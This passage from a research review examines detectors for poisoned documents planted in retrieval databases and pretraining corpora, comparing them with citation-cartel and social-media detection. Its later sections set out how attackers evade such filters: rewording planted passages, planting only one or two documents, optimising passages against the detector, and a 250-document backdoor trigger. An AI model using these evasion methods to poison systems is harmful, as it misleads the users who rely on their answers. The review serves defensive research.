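GuardRAG usually does better than this. In the GPT-4o test on HotpotQA with five planted documents, it reduced attack success from 30% to 8%. But when Jiao and colleagues added honest paraphrases of correct passages to clean search results, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the honest documents and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Adding near-identical copies didn't cause this harm, because GuardRAG removed them before clustering. Its threshold adapts to each question, but it has no independent estimate of how similar honest documents on that subject should be.

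A null model for similarity could supply one. It would estimate the normal similarity of each pair from their topic, and perhaps also from how much each document resembles documents in general, as CIDRE does with journal size. Here is how that might change CleanBase's threshold for two invented topics, if the threshold for the whole database were 0.90:

| Topic | Mean similarity of honest neighbours | Standard deviation | Threshold for the topic |
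|---|---|---|---|
| Small towns in one state | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.935 |
| A rarely used medicine | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

With the single threshold, about 9% of the edges between honest town articles would remain, enough to form cliques. With the topic's own threshold, only about 0.6% would. Topic thresholds would also catch planted documents about the medicine with similarities of 0.85, which the single threshold would miss, but they would miss planted documents about a town with similarities of 0.92. A null model would thus reduce false positives in dense topics but make planted documents in those topics harder to detect.

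Accounting for field greatly reduced the number of flagged journals. But none of the four papers tests a similar correction for document topics, so how much it would help with text is unknown.

CoordGuard's gentler setting comes closest to using a null model, because it compares each score with scores from harmless questions. In one version, Li and colleagues used 500 such questions to set a threshold at which CoordGuard would act on about 10% of harmless questions. It acted on 51% of attacked ones. This controls the overall rate of false alarms, but not which questions get them. A question about a subject with many similar honest passages will still score high, so questions on the same subjects may repeatedly lose their best evidence. Calibrating separately for each kind of subject would help, if the defender had enough harmless questions to do so.

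Even a good null model would have trouble finding planted documents on a subject that hardly anyone else writes about. If planted documents are most of the text on the subject, they determine what level of similarity looks normal. CIDRE can miss a cartel that has its own block for the same reason. The defender would have to estimate normal similarity from comparable subjects or from an older copy of the corpus.

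## How many innocent pages and sites would be flagged?

In a large collection, nearly all the documents that a similarity graph flags would be innocent. On a database of 2.7 million documents, fewer than one in a hundred of CleanBase's flags were correct. Removing the flagged documents can still be reasonable if other documents contain the same information, so it matters which innocent documents a detector flags as well as how many.

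### From error rates to counts

CleanBase wrongly flagged 1.8% of the 2,681,468 legitimate documents in the Natural Questions database, or about 48,300. Jin and colleagues had planted 500 poisoned documents, five for each of 100 questions. CleanBase caught 452 of them (90.4%) when the attack was the version of PoisonedRAG without access to the search model. Of the roughly 48,700 documents it flagged in total, 0.9% were poisoned.

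The same calculation gives very different results for the other five databases, if each of them also had 500 planted documents.

| Database | Honest documents | Wrongly flagged | Planted documents caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5,183 | 5 | 500 | 99% |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 95 | 470 | 83% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 460 | 478 | 51% |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 48,300 | 452 | 0.9% |
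| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 209,300 | 495 | 0.2% |
| FEVER | 5,416,568 | 184,200 | 435 | 0.2% |

CleanBase had higher false positive rates on the larger databases, but their size alone would greatly reduce its precision. Even at SciFact's rate of 0.1%, CleanBase would wrongly flag about 2,700 documents in Natural Questions, and its precision would be only 14%.

The researchers also chose how many documents to plant, and that number affects the share of flags that are correct. If an attacker had targeted one question with five documents, about one flag in 11,000 would have been correct. Checking each document separately doesn't solve the problem. At the false-positive rate measured on a sample, DataSentinel would wrongly flag about 18,800 documents in Natural Questions, and it caught only four of the 500 planted ones.

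If someone ran CleanBase on a hypothetical crawl of two billion pages and its error rates stayed the same, it would wrongly flag 36 million pages. The table shows how many of its flags would be correct for three campaign sizes, taken from cases earlier in this report.

| Planted pages | Caught | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 250, enough for a gibberish backdoor | 226 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 6,500, the comment campaign before filtering | 5,900 | 1 in 6,100 |
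| 40,000, the English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl | 36,200 | 1 in 1,000 |

The second row is too favorable to CleanBase, because CleanBase compares whole documents and a short comment would barely change how similar two pages are. The false positive rate could also be higher on a raw crawl, which has many more near-copies than a question-answering database. Removing duplicates first would lower it, but might also remove some of the planted pages' connections.

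### False alarms on social media

Researchers have tried a similar approach on social media, with accounts as the nodes. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020), Vargas, Emami and Traynor connected Twitter accounts that did the same thing within a minute of each other, such as posting the same link or hashtag. They also connected accounts that retweeted each other, with no time limit. They trained a classifier on simple features of these networks, such as the number of edges and the size of the largest connected group.

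The guilty examples came from ten campaigns that Twitter identified as potentially state-backed. The innocent examples were members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics, and a random set of accounts. Including politicians and academics makes this a much better comparison than random accounts alone, because they coordinate for ordinary reasons.

The classifier's precision reached 98.5% on new activity from campaigns it had already seen, but fell to between 28% and 64% on unseen campaigns and communities, depending on the set-up. The version that caught the most campaign activity, 88%, had a precision of 60%, which implies a false positive rate of very roughly 20% to 30% given the mix of examples in the test. At that rate, if one community in a hundred were a campaign, fewer than 5% of the flags would be correct.

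Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook honest activity for a campaign. Three coincided with reactions in Congress to the 2019 State of the Union address, reactions there to the president's declaration of a national emergency, and Parliament's marking of Remembrance Sunday. They found no such event for the other seven days, which had relatively little coordinated activity. A detector that allowed for major events would therefore still make many of these mistakes.

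Coordination may not be evidence of wrongdoing, even when it is correctly detected. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that activists who agree to post together are coordinated but authentic. It reports that researchers have been fairly successful at detecting coordination, but much less successful at telling whether it is authentic or harmful.

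### How the detectors compare

The next table lists published results for different kinds of detector. The detectors flag different things and use different standards of guilt, so the table doesn't rank them.

| Detector | What it flags | Evidence of guilt | Innocent items flagged | Guilty items caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDRE, tested by Kojaku and colleagues | Group of journals | Clarivate suspended the group | Unknown | 12 of 22 | 14% |
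| Recipient-centred test by Mohasel Arjomandi | Journal, over nine years | Clarivate listed it for stacking | 3.4% | 10 of 28 | About 1% |
| Classifier by Zhuang and colleagues | Journal | Estimated from journals removed from a directory | 2.8% | 38% | 76% |
| Twitter classifier by Vargas and colleagues | A community's activity over a week | Twitter identified the campaign | About 20–30% | 88% | 60% |
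| CleanBase, tested by Jin and colleagues | Document in Natural Questions | Researchers planted it | 1.8% | 90% | 0.9% |

CleanBase has a lower false positive rate than the predatory-journal classifier and catches a much larger share of its targets. Its precision is still far worse because its targets are much rarer. Planted documents made up only 0.02% of Natural Questions, while about 19% of the journals were questionable.

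The true precision in the first two rows could be higher, because Clarivate's lists are incomplete.

### Which innocent pages form clusters?

CleanBase looks for groups of similar documents, so its false positives are honest documents that closely resemble many others. Jin and colleagues don't break down these false positives by type, but the web has some obvious candidates.

| Innocent cluster | What could trigger a flag | What might clear it |
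|---|---|---|
| Syndicated news | The same story on hundreds of sites within hours | A credit to a known news agency |
| Press releases | The same text on the same day, often with links to one company | A named issuer |
| Mirrored documentation | Near-identical pages and site structure | A licence that permits copying and a link to the original project |
| Franchise sites | A shared template, host and tracking code, plus links to each other | An openly shared brand |
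| Small-language communities | A few sites that link to each other and translate the same sources | Comparison with other small languages |
| Specialist fields | A few sites with the same vocabulary and many mutual links | Comparison with other specialist fields |

The first four clusters are openly coordinated, so a detector would correctly find a connection, but it would be a mistake to treat that connection as deception. A better null model wouldn't prevent these false positives, because the similarity is far above what we would expect from independently written pages. Ruling them out requires information about whether the sites disclose their connection, which may take a separate check of the original pages.

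Journals have similar relationships. CIDRE flagged *Laser Physics* and *Laser Physics Letters* after citations from the first to the second rose from 987 in 2010 to 1,984 in 2011. Kojaku and colleagues found no paper or author responsible for more than 8% of those citations. Mohasel Arjomandi lists common innocent explanations for a flag, including the relationship between a society journal and its companion, editorial preferences, and regional communities.

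The last two clusters in the table may involve no coordination. A small field can have one dominant publication, which then receives a large share of the field's citations. *Suppression as a form of liberation?*, a blog post about Clarivate's decisions in 2020, notes that *Zootaxa* published 26.57% of all newly named animal groups in Clarivate's zoological database. The main forum for a rare disease could dominate its subject in the same way, and other sites about the disease would link to it heavily and repeat its advice.

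### Whose text do filters remove?

Corpus filters can make more mistakes on some groups' writing than on others'. Developers often train a quality filter to prefer text that resembles Wikipedia, books or news reports. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested such a filter on US high school newspaper articles matched with local demographic data. The filter favoured articles from larger schools and from more urban, better-educated areas with more expensive homes.

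A page's dialect can also affect whether a filter removes it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open pretraining corpora. It also cites earlier evidence that discarding pages with words on a block list removed a disproportionate amount of text in this dialect from C4, a widely used corpus made from Common Crawl.

These filters score wording and style, so the findings don't prove that a graph detector would have the same bias. But it could have a similar one, because honest pages in a language with little web text may draw on the same few sources and link to the same few sites. A single threshold for the whole web would then flag them more often than honest pages in English.

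The overall false positive rate could easily hide a much higher rate in small languages. Suppose 1% of a corpus is in small languages and a detector wrongly flags 40% of those pages. That adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate, so a developer could see a rate of 1.8% without noticing that the model had lost 40% of its text in these languages.

To notice it, the developer would have to measure errors separately for different communities. *AboutMe* (2024) used website creators' descriptions of themselves to examine the effects of ten quality and English-language filters. A developer could compare the self-descriptions on flagged and unflagged sites in the same way.

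### What does a mistake cost?

Losing an impact factor can hurt a journal and the researchers who publish in it, but its editors know about the decision and can object. Retraction Watch's *Major indexing service rejects appeals by two suppressed journals* describes four appeals in 2020. *Zootaxa* and the *International Journal of Systematic and Evolutionary Microbiology* won theirs, but *Body Image* and *Forensic Science International: Genetics* did not. Nearly 500 forensic scientists from 49 countries signed a petition supporting the genetics journal.

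The *Body Image* case shows how hard it can be to prove innocence. Its editors argued that a high rate of self-citation was natural because it was the only specialist journal in a growing field. Clarivate replied that the journal's authors had also published in 440 different journals and books, and that *Body Image* accounted for only 18% of their output. The editor in chief, Tracy Tylka, objected that the same people also study other subjects, such as eating disorders, so the count was weak evidence of where body image research appears. Both sides were arguing about the null model, because the normal rate of self-citation depends on how the field is defined.

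Appeals to Clarivate succeed when publishers provide more data and a valid explanation for the anomaly, according to Quaderi (2020), who wrote *The positive case for suppression* as editor in chief of the Web of Science. Complaints from a community are not enough on their own. In 2020, Clarivate also began comparing journals' self-citation rates within their subject categories, which should have reduced mistakes in unusual fields.

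The owner of a web page has no comparable process. If a developer drops the page from a pretraining corpus, the owner will probably never find out, but may not lose much. The loss is mainly to people who later ask the model about something the page covered. Removing a whole site from a search system is more like suppressing a journal, because the owner can lose readers.

### Did CleanBase make answers worse?

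CleanBase barely affected retrieval on ordinary questions, with the system finding 53.9% of the relevant documents before cleaning and 53.6% afterwards. But these questions might not have depended on the deleted documents, so Jin and colleagues ran a harder test. They sampled honest documents that CleanBase, PromptGuard or DataSentinel wrongly flagged and used a language model to write a question from each.

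| Defence | Source documents retrieved | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 83.4 |
| CleanBase | 85.0% | 82.8 |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 73.8 |

The answer score barely fell with CleanBase, which Jin and colleagues attribute to redundancy among the documents.

However, the score measures how similar the system's answer is to a reference answer, based on their embeddings, rather than the share of answers that are correct. PromptGuard had removed the source document for most of the questions, yet the score fell by less than ten points. Some of the answers may have come from other documents or from the model's training data. But a wrong answer can also score well if it resembles the right one, for example if only the year is wrong.

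The test also understates the harm from CleanBase's own deletions. PromptGuard flagged far more documents, so it supplied most of the sample. The fall in retrieval from 93.8% to 85.0% suggests that CleanBase had deleted the source for only about one question in ten. If the entire 0.6-point drop came from those questions, their average score fell by about six points.

The losses were larger in some of the smaller databases. Retrieval of the source document fell from 95.2% to 80.8% on ArguAna and from 100% to 78.3% on SciFact, which contains scientific documents, compared with a fall from 94.4% to 92.6% on Natural Questions. The SciFact percentages are consistent with a sample of only 23 questions, so they are weak evidence.

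Redundancy doesn't help when the deleted document is the only source for a fact. CleanBase can also delete the substitutes, because it removes every document in a clique. For example, three articles about small towns might have nearly the same wording but give different populations. Their similar embeddings would make them seem redundant, but deleting them would remove three separate facts. The same could happen to pages about rare medicines or local election results that follow a standard format.

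### Delete, down-weight or review?

On Natural Questions, CleanBase had a precision of 0.9%, removing about 107 honest documents for every planted one, but PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 12%. Deletion at that precision is still worthwhile if the database covers popular subjects and nobody treats a flag as an accusation.

The developer of a pretraining corpus might not mind losing this many pages either. CleanBase's 1.8% is tiny compared with the roughly 95% that ordinary filters removed in Graf and colleagues' simulation. The greater risk is that the 1.8% includes most of what the web has on some small subject.

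Down-weighting is a gentler option. Tylka suggested that Clarivate could ignore self-citations or limit how much they count towards a journal's impact factor, instead of withholding it. Clarivate already stopped counting citations to retracted papers in 2025. Retraction Watch reported that the change affected 1% of journals and that none lost its impact factor.

A retrieval system could similarly give the model only one document from each cluster per question. All three town articles would stay in the database, and a question about one town could still retrieve the right article. This seems better than deleting the cluster, but it would still let one planted document through, which is often enough to change the answer. This limit would therefore work best alongside a consensus defence such as ReliabilityRAG, which is much more effective against one planted passage than against several.

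A developer could include each flagged page in the pretraining data with a probability of one in ten. If a detector flagged all of an attacker's 250 documents, about 25 would remain, well below the 100 that failed to install a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But a fact that appears only on one flagged page would have a 90% chance of disappearing, so down-weighting protects widely repeated information much better than rare information.

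Human review is the best protection for unusual pages, but there isn't enough time to check every flagged page. At two minutes each, the 48,700 flagged documents in Natural Questions would take one person about ten months of full-time work. The 36 million pages in the crawl example would take about 600 people a full year. Reviewing whole clusters would be quicker, but reviewers would still have to notice any page that didn't belong.

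Kojaku and colleagues describe manual inspection as costly, even though they had only 184 groups containing 641 journals to check. Acuña told Physics World that the predatory-journal classifier could help with pre-screening but that people should do the final analysis.

Review is more realistic for whole sites because there are far fewer of them, and more worthwhile because a wrong decision affects many pages. Carragher and colleagues' search for unreliable news sites produced about 2,000 candidates, which a small team could check. During the review, a developer could keep new text from those sites out of the corpus and leave the existing text in place. Clarivate does something similar when it puts a journal's indexing on hold. According to Retraction Watch, Clarivate lifted the hold on *Heliyon* after an internal audit and more than 650 retractions, but removed another journal, *Cureus*,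 from the Web of Science.

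## How do adversaries adapt, and what does it cost them?

Adversaries usually change whatever a detector measures, and how much this weakens their attack depends on how much the attack relied on it. In tests, planted documents that resembled each other less got past CleanBase more often, but most of these attacks also worked less well. Varying only the wording, however, has almost no downside for an attacker, and in one experiment it made the planted answer much more persuasive.

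### What manipulators did when self-citation was risky

In 2012, the publisher of the Journal Citation Reports excluded 51 journals, 48 for self-citation and three for stacking. The stacking was crude. *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking* (Heneberg, 2016) describes an article in *Medical Science Monitor* with 490 references, 445 of them to recent papers in *Cell Transplantation* and 44 to recent papers in *Medical Science Monitor* itself. Three of the article's four authors were editors of *Cell Transplantation*.

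Heneberg also found a subtler case in three physics journals from one Romanian publisher. In 2014, between 56% and 65% of the citations to each journal's papers from the previous year came from the three journals combined. Yet no journal's self-citation rate exceeded 34%, which was low enough to escape exclusion. One of them, the *Proceedings of the Romanian Academy, Series A*, raised its impact factor from 0.088 in 2009 to 1.658 in 2014. Removing its self-citations would have lowered the 2014 figure only to 1.429.

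The timing of the citations revealed the arrangement. The group rarely cited papers too old to count towards the impact factor. For papers published four years earlier, the three journals received only one, three and seven citations. Heneberg suggested searching for other groups by comparing citations inside the two-year window with later ones, and CIDRE's first condition uses a similar principle.

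These journals avoided a rule against self-citation, but nothing in the data indicates that they had previously relied on self-citation and then switched. Stacking also seems to have added to self-citation instead of replacing it. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Impact Factor Biased Journal Self-Citations* (Chorus and Waltman, 2016) found that the share of journals whose self-citations very heavily favoured papers that count towards the impact factor was stable from the 1980s to the early 2000s, then rose strongly in every field. In a round of 20 suppressions reported in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Impact Factor Denied to 20 Journals For Self-Citation, Stacking*, 14 were for self-citation.

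### Bought and invisible citations

Authors can also buy citations. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invented an author, gave him 20 papers written by a language model, and bought 50 citations for his Google Scholar profile.

They also examined five real authors with suspicious profiles. On average, 96% of the citations these authors received in their peak year on Google Scholar were missing from Scopus, compared with 43% for similar authors. Ten papers each cited the same 45 works by one of these authors. In 18 of the 50 citing papers examined, the suspicious author's works were listed in the bibliography but never cited in the text.

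Ibrahim and colleagues proposed a measure of this bulk citing, the c²-index. It is the largest number *n* for which *n* papers each cite the author at least *n* times. The five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45. In a random sample of 900 authors, the highest score was 25, and most had never been cited more than once in the same paper. Because a paper can also cite a pioneer many times, the researchers multiplied the index by the share of the author's citations that came from those *n* papers. No Nobel laureate scored above 2 on this version, while four scientists involved in public scandals scored above 5. In Microsoft Academic Graph, 485 people scored 5 or more, but nobody has checked how many of them did anything wrong.

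A seller could avoid a high score by spreading the citations across more papers. Ten papers can deliver 450 citations if each has 45, but the seller needs 450 papers if each has only one. A detector should force this kind of extra work on sellers. The work was substantial when somebody had to write each paper, but it may not be now that AI can generate them. *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (2025) describes clusters of apparently AI-generated papers on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, that disproportionately cite one person.

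The method that takes the least work requires no new papers. When a publisher registers an article with Crossref, it can add references that the article doesn't contain. *Sneaked references* (2023) first reported the practice in three journals from one publisher, where at least 5,978 of 65,836 registered references were false. The false references mainly benefited two authors.

Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, found a much larger case at the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*. The records of 2,782 of its articles contained 80,205 such references, about 29 per article, all citing the journal itself. The investigation began with an article that the Problematic Paper Screener had flagged for tortured phrases and that had collected 237 citations within three months of publication.

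CIDRE would miss this scheme because its scores leave out a journal's citations to itself. An ordinary self-citation check could find the excess but couldn't show that the references were false. Besançon and colleagues showed this by searching the text of each article for every registered reference. A registered reference that isn't in the article is better evidence than an excess of citations, because a shared subject can't explain it. The search is also more work, because someone has to obtain and process every PDF. A quicker check, which only compared the number of registered references with the number extracted from the PDF, overestimated the number of false references by 7% because the extraction software misses some real ones.

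In each of these cases, the manipulators left a new trace. Finding it meant looking at something the previous check had ignored, such as the number of citations per paper, their timing, or the text of the article. Paper mills are adapting more simply, by moving the same business to other journals when the ones they use are delisted.

### Does varied wording get past a filter?

In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) tested the most obvious change that someone planting documents could make, which is to say the same thing in different words in each passage. "Polymorphic" refers to this rewording, and "Sybil" is a security term for one party posing as many.

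They used a language model to write six passages of about 100 words for each of 500 questions, all supporting the same false answer. In one version the six were practically identical, and in the other they varied. The researchers measured the resemblance between two passages as

> word overlap = number of different words in both ÷ number of different words in either

Identical passages have an overlap score of 1. The varied ones averaged 0.27, so a filter that flagged scores of at least 0.60 caught every identical group and none of the varied ones.

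Lee and Kim also tried an embedding filter, which compares meaning. It caught all the identical groups at every threshold, but its results for the varied groups depended heavily on the setting:

| Similarity threshold | Varied groups caught | Honest pairs on the same topic wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The false positive rate is for pairs of passages, so the middle setting is a worse compromise than it looks. Ten honest passages on one topic make 45 pairs, which would produce about 0.8 wrongly flagged pairs on average at a rate of 1.8%, and more than five at 12.1%.

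Two other filters caught nearly all the groups of both kinds. One flagged text that GPT-2, an older language model, could easily predict. Lee and Kim don't report how often either filter flagged honest passages, and a lot of honest prose is easy to predict, so these results are weak evidence of whether the filters would be usable.

Varied wording also misled the model more often. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, ten passages per question. Six were planted, two supported the correct answer, and two were other passages from the search.

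| Model's response | Six identical passages | Six varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Another wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |

The identical passages reduced accuracy slightly more, but mostly by confusing the model or making it decline to answer. The varied passages were more than five times as likely to produce the answer the attacker wanted, perhaps because they looked like independent sources.

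This suggests that evading a detector need not weaken the attack, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The test used one model and a fixed mix of passages, and exact copies are an extreme baseline. PoisonedRAG's passages already vary somewhat, so an attacker who switched from those to more varied ones would gain less than one who switched from exact copies. In a larger test where the system ranked the passages itself, five models gave the attacker's answer to 15% to 22% of questions when varied passages were planted, compared with about 1% when none were.

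### Attackers who know about CleanBase

CleanBase compares documents by meaning, so changing a few words isn't enough to evade it. Jin and colleagues tested two stronger attackers, both based on PoisonedRAG. The first knew how CleanBase works but not its settings, and had a language model rewrite the planted documents to be as different from each other as possible. The second knew everything about CleanBase and the search system, and adjusted the documents directly to match the question but not each other.

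| Attacker | Attack success before adapting, no CleanBase | After adapting, no CleanBase | After adapting, with CleanBase | Planted documents missed after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial knowledge | 52.7% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 20.3% |
| Full knowledge | 48.8% | 38.7% | 37.3% | 96.1% |

Jin and colleagues describe these results as evidence of robustness, because attackers who evade CleanBase succeed less often than they would have without it. That is true on average for both attackers, but for different reasons. With partial knowledge, success fell by 33 points, 27 of them because CleanBase removed documents. With full knowledge, CleanBase removed almost nothing, and success fell by 11.5 points, about ten of them because the attacker used weaker documents to evade it.

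The effect of adapting on attack success without CleanBase also varied between databases. The attacker with full knowledge fell from 90% to 60% success on Natural Questions. The attacker with partial knowledge barely changed on HotpotQA (93% before adapting and 94% after) and rose from 13% to 17% on FEVER. With 100 questions per database, these two small increases could easily be due to chance, but they aren't evidence that adapting made the attack less successful.

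The benefit of adapting depends on how well the detector worked beforehand. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed most of the fully informed attacker's documents even before the attacker tried to evade it, and adapting lowered the attack's success rate from 73% to 57%. On HotpotQA, where CleanBase had caught most of the documents, adapting raised the success rate from 28% to 77%.

An attacker can also plant only one or two documents per question, which is too few for CleanBase to flag. On FiQA, a database of financial questions, the attack without access to the search model succeeded 42% of the time with five documents and 29% with two. With CleanBase in place, the same attack with five documents succeeded only 13% of the time in the main test. An attacker facing CleanBase would therefore do better with two documents than with five, and would have less to write.

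### Attackers who know about CoordGuard

CoordGuard held up better when attackers adapted. Li and colleagues found that paraphrasing made planted passages easier to detect, possibly because paraphrases of one text are closer in meaning than passages written separately. The AUC for separating attacked questions from harmless ones was 0.926 with paraphrased passages and 0.804 with the standard ones. Changing the passages to rank higher in the search also made them easier to detect, because CoordGuard uses relevance to the question as part of its evidence.

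The next table shows three changes attackers might try. CoordGuard ran in its strictest mode, which removes every group of passages it finds.

| Change | Attack success without CoordGuard | Attack success with CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Passages give different reasons for the same false answer | 55.8% → 67.8% | 15.1% → 14.4% |
| Attacker picks passages with low CoordGuard scores | about 59% before and after | 18.0% → 21.9% |
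| Attacker picks passages with low scores that still mislead the model | 59% → 74% | 16.6% → 22.5% |

None of these changes weakened the attack on an undefended system, and two made it considerably stronger, so the attackers lost no effectiveness by trying to evade detection. CoordGuard still protected the system because the attackers couldn't evade it by much. Passages that gave different reasons still mentioned the subject of the question, so they remained relevant and close to one another, and their average score rose.

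Passages written to be less coordinated were harder to detect, and the detector's AUC fell to 0.690. They succeeded 29.0% of the time with CoordGuard and 55.0% without it. Li and colleagues treat the 29.0% as an increase over their main result of 16.7%. However, the set-ups differed between tests, and in one of them the standard passages succeeded 32.9% of the time with CoordGuard, so it is hard to say how much the attacker gained.

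These results are for the strictest mode. The gentler version, which acts only on high scores, has fewer false positives but is easier to evade if the threshold is very high. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for harmless questions, an attacker who picked low-scoring passages cut the share of attacked questions on which CoordGuard acted from 33% to 13%. Attack success rose to 50.5%, not far below the undefended rate. At the 80th percentile, the same attacker gained nothing. The embedding filter set to 0.99 showed the same tradeoff.

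Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises the passages against the whole defended system. Such an attack would be closer to the fully informed attack on CleanBase, and CoordGuard could perform much worse against it.

### What can camouflage hide?

Fraud researchers call the honest-looking links that a fraudster adds to blend in camouflage. Some graph methods have mathematical guarantees against it. They rely on a measure of density that ignores links to the outside:

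> density = links between members of the group ÷ number of members

Suppose 20 sites have 100 links to each other, a density of 5 links per site. If they add 1,000 links to newspapers, the density is still 5 because the links within the group haven't changed. A score based on the share of the sites' links that stay within the group would be easy to dilute, since that share would fall from 100% to 9%.

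FRAUDAR, a fraud detector from 2016, applies a version of this density to graphs of accounts and the things they link to, such as products. This version gives less weight to links to popular targets, which attract honest accounts too. The FRAUDAR paper proves that adding links to honest targets can't lower a fraudulent group's score, and that the detector's fast search finds a group with at least half the highest possible score.

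CIDRE has no such protection for donors. Its donor score is a share of the donor's outgoing citations, so large donors such as *Optik* escaped it. The recipient score is more robust because a donor can't change it by citing other journals. That is another reason to prefer Mohasel Arjomandi's recipient-centred test if manipulators are likely to adapt.

Community detection is easier to mislead than a density score. Many of these algorithms compare a group's inside links with its outside ones, so adding enough outside links can make them merge a suspicious group into a larger, innocent community. The group can hide more thoroughly by also removing links between its own members, which density guarantees don't cover because the group is then less dense.

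Citation cartels and link farms can't remove many of their links to avoid detection, because they need those links. Someone planting documents can reword them to weaken the edges of a similarity graph, and the attack may still work just as well.

CleanBase comes with a guarantee of its own, but it depends on how similar the planted documents are. Let *q* be the probability that two documents planted for the same question are similar enough to keep their edge. If at least three such documents exist, and other documents don't crowd them out of each other's nearest neighbours, then

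> share of planted documents caught ≥ q³

The guarantee weakens quickly as *q* falls because a group of three needs all three edges. If *q* is 0.95, CleanBase should catch at least 86% of the documents. If an attacker reduces *q* to 0.5, the guarantee falls to 13%, and it disappears as *q* approaches zero. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers can weaken the guarantee by lowering *q*.

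They also tried replacing CleanBase's groups of three with a standard search for the densest part of the graph. On Natural Questions, this missed 16.6% of PoisonedRAG's documents instead of 9.6%, with the same false positive rate. The search measures density as edges per document, so a small group can't have a high density. Five documents that are all joined to each other have ten edges and a density of 2, while a hundred honest articles that are each joined to ten of the others have a density of 5. A search guaranteed to find the densest group would therefore choose the honest articles.

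### Does giving up density weaken the attack?

The main argument for graph methods is that an attacker can escape only by making the planted items less dense, and that this makes the attack less effective. For retrieval, part of the argument follows from geometry. Documents that all match the same question can't be entirely unlike each other. If *m* documents each have a similarity of *c* to the question, measured by the angle between their embeddings, then their average similarity to each other is at least

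> c² − (1 − c²) ÷ (m − 1)

| Similarity to the question | Minimum for two documents | Minimum for five documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The more documents the attacker plants, and the better they match the question, the more they must resemble each other. But the minimum resemblance is too low to guarantee detection. With a CleanBase threshold of 0.90, five documents would need a similarity of about 0.96 to the question before their average similarity to each other had to reach the threshold. This minimum also applies only if the search and the detector use the same embedding model, as they did in Jin and colleagues' adaptive tests. If the models differ, documents can be close to the question in the search model but far from each other in the detector's model.

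Real text can't produce every possible embedding, so most attackers will stay well above the minimum. This may be why CleanBase still caught about 80% of the documents that the language model GPT-4o-mini had rewritten, but only 4% of those that the fully informed attacker had adjusted directly. Keeping the detector's embedding model secret could help, as long as the attacker can't guess it. But GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. Current models are much more capable, so an attacker with only partial knowledge might now do better.

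The argument is weaker when an attack needs only a few documents. In Li and colleagues' controlled test without a defence, planting one passage instead of three removed all the density but reduced the attack's effectiveness by less than ten points. Against CoordGuard, one passage worked better than three.

The geometric argument hardly applies in pretraining, because the documents don't have to match a particular question or compete for five places in a search result. The 250 documents that installed a gibberish backdoor had to share a trigger phrase, but a graph that compares whole documents might not connect pages that have only a short phrase in common. An attacker who wants to spread an opinion has to repeat a message, which is easier to detect, but can still word it in many ways.

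Varying the passages also takes little work. Lee and Kim wrote theirs with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. Generating a benchmark that kept 2,982 groups of six passages took 48 hours of processor time, or about ten seconds per passage. At that rate, 250 varied passages would take about 40 minutes. Spreading 450 citations over 450 papers, the equivalent change for a citation seller, used to take far more work, but text generators are removing much of that work too.

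A language model can reword a page in seconds, but it can't give a new domain ten years of history or make an established site accept a comment. Sites run by one operator may also share a host and a template, as the Pravda sites did, and giving each site its own still takes money and ongoing care. Connections like these should be harder to remove than similar wording, although no study has measured what removing them would cost an operator.
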